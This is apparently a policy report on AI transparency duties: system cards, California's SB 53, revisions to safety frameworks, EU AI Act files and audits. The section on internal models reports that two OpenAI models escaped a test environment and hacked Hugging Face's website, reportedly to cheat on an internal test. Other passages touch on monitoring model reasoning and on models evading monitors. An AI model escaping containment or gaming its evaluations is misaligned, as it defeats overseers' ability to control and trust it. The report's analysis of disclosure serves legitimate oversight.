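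*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) is a narrower audit of the latest cards and published research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It concerns the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which developers can read to catch misbehavior. The audit rates each company's disclosure on five indicators as full, partial or missing. A partial rating typically means that the company reported on only one domain or method, put the information in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The most notable finding was that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reported the improvement in monitoring from reading this reasoning, a figure no developer had included in a standard release before. The paper recommends repeating the audit with evaluators who have access inside the companies.

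### What California made compulsory

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

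The law therefore sets a date and a list of topics but leaves the quality of testing to the developer. It does not specify which tests to run or how much detail a summary needs, and it only encourages companies to match industry best practice. Large parts of a typical card, such as results on hallucination, bias or flattery, remain voluntary.

The ban on false statements may matter more than the list. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. A company would clearly be in breach if its card denied a danger its own testers had found. It might also be in breach if it reported three reassuring tests and omitted a fourth, alarming one, because a true statement can mislead. But a company that runs weak tests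 and reports the results honestly has said nothing false, so the ban gives it no reason to run stronger ones.

The legislature softened these rules before passing them. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the final maximum as $1 million. According to a separate California Legislature analysis, the penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish a compliant document, make a banned statement or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the analysis mentions no fine for them.

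### Late cards and alleged breaches

Before the law took effect, companies could publish a card late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and explained that the early release was experimental. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

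SB 53 would make excuses like these harder to use. Calling a release experimental does not exempt it, because the definition of "deploy" in AGORA's copy of the Act covers any release to outsiders for their use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on computing power, whatever the company calls it. The phrase "substantially modified" is the weak point, because each large developer's own framework describes how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A company that releases frequent updates therefore has some control over how often it must publish.

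The first public accusation under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research once it reached "high" cyber risk, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the system card, which said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

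Critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for autonomous work. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The good-faith exemption might protect what OpenAI wrote in the card, but it covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and a court would have to decide what the framework meant. The system card is awkward evidence for OpenAI because the company published its clarification of the rule when it released the model the clarification was for. Still, outsiders could raise the issue within days using only public documents, which would have been very difficult without a card.

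A second accusation followed in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. This would be easier to settle than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it depends mainly on whether the promised documents exist. California's attorney general is formally investigating OpenAI, but *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) ties that investigation to a different matter, an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The department adds that it is monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly.

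### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's website, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attack exposed a gap in the duty to publish. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and using a model inside the company does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without publishing a card. The state receives confidential risk summaries, normally every three months.

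Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Such monitoring would produce more records inside companies, but the public would see them only if the law also required companies to publish them.

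Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what such a publication could contain. They focus on models that do sensitive work inside a laboratory, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same models. Their questions fall under four headings:

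- **Capabilities:** how the internal model differs from those on sale, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks it performs, whether it works unsupervised for minutes or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.
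- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if the model misbehaves.

The question about human review is especially useful because the answer is a number that an auditor could later compare with the company's records. If a model inserted a flaw into its successor, the number would also help the auditor judge whether someone should have noticed.

Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Figures on computing use could reveal to competitors that a major new model is coming and push them to speed up their own work. A description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose putting short summaries in public system cards and giving sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. To limit the work, companies could report test scores at each major internal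 update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

This seems workable for most of the list, partly because companies already disclose some of it when it suits them. Anthropic has published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. It is harder to get companies to disclose embarrassing facts. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators will find a company's practices concerning, but argue that finding problems early is in the developer's own interest. That may be true over several years, but it is a weak incentive for a company racing to release its next model.

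### Models that other people modify

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, a model whose developer has published its trained parameters. Retraining can remove safeguards, so the original model's card may be wrong about the modified version. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. But many developers wrote only a general warning that the model might generate harmful content, without explaining how they had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed.

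Chae and colleagues used keyword counts to measure how much developers wrote about governance. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so users evidently don't avoid models whose cards say little. Who made the model mattered much more, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Developers also rarely disclose which other models influenced theirs. They often train a new model on another model's answers, and the new model may pick up the other's habits and faults along with its skills. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would record these influences, the source of the model's safety training and the results of realistic attacks on the model. If several models shared a flaw, such a record would help an investigator trace its source.

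Most people who modify models fall outside SB 53. A small company that retrains someone else's frontier model on a modest budget would probably not reach the law's computing threshold, so it would not have to publish a transparency report. The original developer's report stays online, but it describes the model before it was modified.

### How much a card is worth

Supporters hope cards will let buyers and regulators compare models. At present this works best within one company, where a reader can follow the same test from one model to the next. Comparisons between companies usually fail because their cards use different tests, settings and section names. A stronger argument for cards is accountability, because a dated public statement limits what the company can later claim about what it knew at release. If a developer reported in February that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks,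 it could not credibly tell a court in June that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The main objection to model and system cards is that the company chooses the tests, grades them and decides what to publish, usually with no outside check on the complete results. A long card may even mislead readers, who see fifty tests and assume that nothing important is missing. This is a good reason not to treat cards as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to abolish them, since outsiders would then have even fewer statements to challenge.

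Two proposals would at least make the statements easier to compare. Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish 20 to 30 essential fields in a format that software can read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would combine a common reporting framework with information about each benchmark and data from individual test runs, including the prompts, the model's answers and the settings. Raw test data would let skeptics check the grading, which is an improvement over publishing only a score. But the developer would still supply the data, and neither format would reveal tests that the developer ran but didn't report.

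## Safety frameworks and the record of their changes

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a few words in OpenAI's safety framework, and settling such a dispute requires the wording that applied at the time. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model above a certain level of risk. In May it releases such a model without the tests, and in June it deletes the promise. An investigator who visits the company's website in August will find a framework that the company seems to have followed. To show a breach, she needs the May text and evidence of when it was in force.

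Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Most of these frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous ability they cover. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, so a court may judge a developer's earlier conduct by a sentence that the developer has since deleted.

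### What a company owes when it changes its framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's section on frameworks, in Public.Law's copy, does not define a material modification or require the company to mark what it changed or keep the old version online. The company may also use the modified framework for up to 30 days before publishing it.

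The EU's Code of Practice has stricter rules for documenting changes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has signed the code to attach a changelog to every update, with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. The company must also send each update to the AI Office within five business days, so the AI Office should have a complete, dated series of versions. California gives the public only the current text, and anyone who wants an earlier version must depend on the company or an archive having kept it.

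Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, assembled 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and had to get some of the files from the Internet Archive. In nine cases, a company had replaced a file with altered text but kept the same version label. Most of these edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework this way. It removed the words covering models that matched the most advanced ones, so the framework applied only to models that exceeded them. A citation to version 1.1 could therefore refer to either text.

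### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how much readers could learn about a revision from the company's own account of it. The account might be a changelog, an announcement, or a redline (a copy that marks every insertion and deletion). Seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and coded 710 commitments, counting any statement that bound a company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

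Each commitment in the older version was unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" was material, but renumbering a section was not.

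Zhu's scheme then classifies every material change by comparing it with the company's account. A change is announced if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance of the change. All other changes are classified as silent.

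| Change | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026: a "high" risk result no longer rules out release if safeguards reduce the risk | Changelog entry describing the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Announcement that the company had "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
| OpenAI, 2025: replaced a promise of continued access for governments and outside researchers with a discretionary clause on outside testing | Twelve-item changelog that omits it | Silent |
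| xAI, 2026: replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with general criteria | None | Left out of the rate |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company does not identify in its account. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, announces 8, partly announces 6 and stays silent on 6. Its strict rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, and its lenient rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent.

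### What the comparison found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent by the strict measure and 30 percent by the lenient one. The difference, about a third of the changes, consists of those for which the company pointed readers to roughly the right topic but did not identify the change itself. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the two rates to about 71 and 43 percent.

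By the strict measure, the share of material changes that changelogs left unidentified ranged from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's 2026 revision to 86 percent for Microsoft, which listed six changelog items for 21 material changes. Longer explanations did little to reduce this share. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to establish this.

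Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakenings were just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted as weakened any commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but excluding these cases lowers the 75 percent figure only to 70 percent. Dropping a promise to pause training also counts the same as making a small change to a review schedule.

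Companies were less open about changes that weakened their obligations. On the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore seem to mention the subject of a change about as often in both cases, but to be vaguer about what changed when it was a weakening. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and the people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe what they have added. Either way, an outsider who relies on the changelog gets too favorable an impression of the changes.

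### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human coder. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, coded the entries first, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 produced one correction. The same model repeated the coding three more times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model coded those entries again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50.

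The checks support the results on whether a change was material much better than those on whether the company had announced it. The two outside models agreed closely with Zhu on the first question. On the second, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change had been announced or partly announced.

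The lenient rate is the less reliable of the two headline figures. It fell from 53 to 30 percent in the re-examination, when Zhu reclassified dozens of silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Both rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If each section is one unit, and counts as announced when any change in it was announced, the strict rate falls to 49 percent.

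All the models were versions of Claude, so they may miss the same things, and the study included Anthropic's own framework. Zhu has published the documents, codes and instructions so that others can repeat the work. For now, the safest reading is that companies fail to identify a large share of their changes, probably more than half by a strict standard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

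Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead in building an extremely capable model. The new version kept the company's existing safeguards but turned some demanding measures, including protecting its models from theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

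Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post the same day. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge but no one could show that it was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It replaced the old commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

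Readers could easily learn about the main change, which Zhu codes as announced. The smaller changes were much harder to find. Anthropic's policy page (2026) links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, by far the largest revision. The changelog entry for 3.0, reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), consists of two sentences and a link to the post. But the company left the old versions online, so readers could compare them in a few hours.

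Zhu compared versions of Anthropic's policy and found 86 material changes. Anthropic had announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and not announced 27. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved commitments on security audits into a separate document. Williams and Freund compared the texts independently and noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation. Their finding is useful support for Zhu's because it comes from two human readers.

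The old versions also complicate the claim that Anthropic suddenly broke a firm promise. As Williams and Freund point out, the policy had always contained an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The same revision replaced one general commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", a change that Zhu codes as silent. Anthropic wrote in its changelog at the time that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

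Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct this impression. They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They still came to view the change more favorably, because an open retreat is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They also report Anthropic's argument, relevant to record-keeping, that the company has an incentive not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force a costly pause. The argument is plausible, but it applies to any rule that attaches a consequence to a finding, including most safety laws.

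In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This clarification does little for accountability, because Anthropic cannot breach it, whether or not it pauses. Version 3.2, also from April, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult on changes to the policy, request outside review of the risk reports. That partly answers the complaint about self-reporting.

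SB 53 would probably not have let California enforce the old promise, because Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the law's requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Other developers could also put their ambitious promises in a separate document from their enforceable ones.

### A list of changes instead of a reason

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires a justification, which may not tell readers what changed. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That is possibly a good reason,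 but readers cannot tell from it that the reviews may now happen half as often. The European requirement to describe "how and why" a framework changed is closer to a list, although a company could argue that a line like Microsoft's satisfies it.

A list of changes is also easier to prove wrong. Anyone with both versions of the framework can find a weakening that the company left out, and the omission might count as a misleading statement under SB 53. By contrast, a claim that a revision reflects the company's evolving understanding of risk is almost impossible to disprove.

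Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, and tested this on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries left two of them unclear. Anthropic had described the revision as mostly clarification, but Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings. However, a redline does not show which edits loosen a commitment, because it marks a changed comma and a deleted promise in the same way. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, it would mark almost the whole document. A list of changes would be much more useful there, even though the company would decide which changes were important enough to include.

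Listing the weakened commitments would take little work, since a company's own staff know what they changed. Anthropic came close to doing this in July 2026, when it itemized five changes in version 3.4 of its safety framework. Under one of them, the company must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who hold regular clearance. A more serious drawback is that companies might write vaguer commitments so that they have fewer weakenings to list.

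A list of changes is also of little use once the earlier text is unavailable. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, although SB 53 does not require one. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them. Readers can learn from the changelog that Anthropic "revised our threshold for novel chemical/biological weapons production" in June, but they cannot compare the old threshold with the new one to see whether it became stricter or looser.

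## Confidential technical files, regulators' requests and outside audits

The AI Office, unlike the public, can demand documents that a company never published. Every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from some open-source developers, must have a technical file ready in case the office asks for it. The file should contain far more than a system card, but it is still only the company's own account until somebody checks it.

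### What the European file must contain

A provider must "draw up and keep up-to-date" documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. *Annex XI* of the AI Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters (the values it learned in training) and energy consumption, the computing power and time used for training, and how the provider obtained and selected the data. The provider must also explain its main design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made".

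Written assumptions are useful to an investigator because later events can prove them wrong. Suppose a provider wrote that it expected its filters to stop nearly all requests for help with malware, but users got around them within a week. An investigator could ask what testing the provider had based that expectation on and when it learned that the expectation was wrong.

The Act requires more for models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could seriously affect health, security or basic rights across the EU. Their providers must describe their evaluation methods and results in detail, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Open-source developers need a file only for models in this category. The Act requires all the contents only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a provider may be able to argue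 that a short entry was enough.

The Code of Practice turns this list into a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*. Each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Those companies should receive their information without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities must request theirs. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

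Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must also write a Safety and Security Model Report and send it to the AI Office without waiting for a request. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the EU market, and signatories may redact it only where national security law requires. The company explains in the report why it considered the risks acceptable, what conditions would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

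The Model Report is probably the best document in the European system for holding a company accountable after the fact. It records the company's reasoning at the time of release, and the company cannot quietly rewrite it later because the AI Office has a copy. The technical file, by contrast, stays with the provider or its representative until someone asks for it.

The code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company must describe how it assigns these roles in its safety framework, so an investigator should at least know whose decisions to ask about first.

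The AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### How long the records must last

Article 53 sets no retention period, but *Article 54* requires the EU representative of a provider based outside the Union to keep a copy of the file for ten years after the model goes on the market. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to the same period and extends it to superseded versions of the documentation, which should let an investigator see what a company changed after an accident. A European developer that has not signed has no fixed period under either article, only a duty to keep its file up to date.

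American state laws protect a narrower set of material. SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Readers can therefore tell that text was removed, but SB 53 doesn't create a power like the AI Office's to request it. California's attorney general would probably have to use a subpoena, as he has in his investigation of OpenAI.

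| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, under Article 53 alone | Provider | No stated period |
| Technical file of a non-EU provider | Its representative in the EU | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Model documentation under the Code of Practice, including old versions | Signatory | Until 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards, under the code's safety chapter | Signatory whose model has systemic risk | At least 10 years after the model reaches the market |
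| Unredacted text behind a public document, under SB 53 | Developer | 5 years |
| Unredacted audit report, under the Illinois law | Large developer | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

Keeping a file for ten years should be enough for most European cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. For a continuing breach, the period starts only when the breach stops. The ten years of record-keeping could therefore end too early if a model stayed on sale for most of a decade, though companies usually replace models much sooner.

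### From an information request to a fine

The Commission publishes the current text of the articles that govern its powers: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. These powers could come into play if the AI Office suspected that a provider had understated its model's ability to hack computers.

1. The office may begin with a "structured dialogue". The Commission then sends a request that states its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a bad answer. It can demand the technical file and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.
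2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand the same access as the provider's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code.
3. The Commission can require the provider to correct its documentation or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments on systemic risks, which the Commission can make binding.
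4. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The ceiling is the same 3 percent of turnover or €15 million as for a missing training data summary, and the breach must be intentional or negligent.

The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer to its first request without testing the model. Article 101 caps this fine at 3 percent of turnover, the same as for other breaches, although Christoph puts the cap at 1 percent. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found a breach on first examination.

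One of these powers depends heavily on technical staff. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office can't run or commission a good evaluation, the Commission can't use this power, even if the provider's file is alarming.

Under its July regulation, the Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging of the officials' tests. A company that could watch the tests might work out what the officials suspected, or train the model to pass. But the Commission may then hold the only full record of the evaluation. If the Commission uses the results in a case, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents, under strict confidentiality.

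### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they use cybersecurity and physical security to protect their models from theft by people or AI. They also had to explain how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

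More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, they included developers that had not published a training data summary or had ignored informal questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Virkkunen would not name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so a company's absence from the list did not necessarily mean the office had ignored it. According to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission confirmed that it had recently discussed cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not confirm whether either had received a formal request.

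The answers are confidential. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, infers from the questions that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Euractiv adds that a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

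In May, Christoph had said the office might begin by sending routine requests to everyone who had signed the code, to find gaps early, or might wait for something to go wrong. The office did something in between. It sent copyright questions to companies with visible gaps, and it sent security questions after several widely reported hacking incidents involving AI models.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers, including formal requests, in reserve. Dialogues are quicker and may be franker. But Article 101 ties its fines for misleading information to formal requests, so a careless answer in a meeting probably carries less risk for a company than one in a formal reply.

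The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting. By either count, the office has little more than one safety specialist for each company it questioned in August. Christoph cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

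### How to catch a false entry

Suppose a provider writes in its file that its model gave dangerous answers to 8 of 200 questions about pathogens. An official or auditor could check this in several ways, some much more expensive than others.

| Method | What the checker does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Compares the file with the legal requirements and with the company's other documents | Missing sections, bad arithmetic, contradictions with the system card | A false figure that the company repeats consistently |
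| Audit against source records | Traces the figure back to the original transcripts, grades and dates | Altered scores, backdated tests, tests the company ran but left out | A weak test that the company recorded honestly |
| Independent rerun | Tests the model again, perhaps with harder questions | Results that nobody can reproduce, dangers that the company's testers missed | What the company knew at the time |

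A desk review is cheap enough to do for every file, but a careful liar will pass it. It is best at finding carelessness.

An audit against source records is the natural choice for disputes about honesty. The auditor does not have to read everything. If the company recorded the wrong grade for 5 percent of the answers, an auditor who reads 60 random transcripts has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. With five transcripts, the minimum in a Model Report, the chance is about 23 percent. The company also chooses those five itself, although the AI Office can ask for more.

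Omitted tests are harder to find than altered ones, because the auditor needs a complete list of the tests the company ran. Computing bills can help, since every large test uses processor time that the company's finance department has to account for. If the bills show twelve large test runs on a model and the file describes nine, the auditor can ask about the other three.

Of these methods, only rerunning the tests can reveal that a company has fooled itself. If its testers asked easy questions or gave up too soon, their records will be in order but their conclusion will still be wrong. However, models don't always give the same answer twice, so a different result may be due to chance. If the original test produced 8 dangerous answers, 12 in the rerun would be an ordinary fluctuation, but 24 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times and would need an explanation.

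If an evaluation from 2026 is rerun in 2028 with a worse result, that does not prove the company lied in 2026, because testers may have learned better methods since. An investigator needs the original records to establish what the company knew, and a rerun helps mainly by showing where to look. The AI Office can demand source records under Article 91, so its staff could do many useful audits without paying for a full evaluation.

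### Matching the file to the model

Checks by regulators and outside auditors depend on having the right model. Companies often test several versions during development, release one of them and then update it under the same name. A test result is weak evidence about an accident if nobody can show that the model involved was the one tested.

Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers to document a model's release date, architecture and number of parameters, but not a version number or any unique identifier for the weights. Two versions of a model can have the same architecture and number of parameters and still behave very differently.

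The Code of Practice is better because its form, as copied in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, requires the company to give the model's unique identifier, list its publicly available versions and supply evidence of authenticity. For a downloadable model, good evidence would be a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Any change to the weights would produce a different code, so an investigator could confirm a match in minutes. Confirming a match is much harder when customers reach the model only through the company's servers, because the company can replace the model without changing the web address.

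A useful entry would link each test result to the hash of the tested version and give the dates when customers used that version. It would also record the instructions and filters around the model, since these affect its behavior. An investigator could then establish, for example, that a company had tested one version in March and sold another in April.

The retention rules cover documents about a model, not the model itself. If a provider deleted an old model's weights, even the AI Office could not rerun the tests and would have to rely on the source records, if they still existed.

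### Outside auditors in the United States

American governments have so far relied more on outside auditors than on officials with access to models. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and a federal arrangement is expected to start sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. They made the agreement under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026).

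Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

An audit of internal controls is also limited. The auditor checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, for example whether a second person confirms every test result. That makes false records less likely, but a company could pass with tests that are far too easy. The Accord's auditors will contribute more to accountability if they can trace figures to source records and if people outside the company can read their conclusions. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings may be able to change auditors or leave the arrangement.

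On 18 November 2026 California released recommendations for new laws that would go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents.

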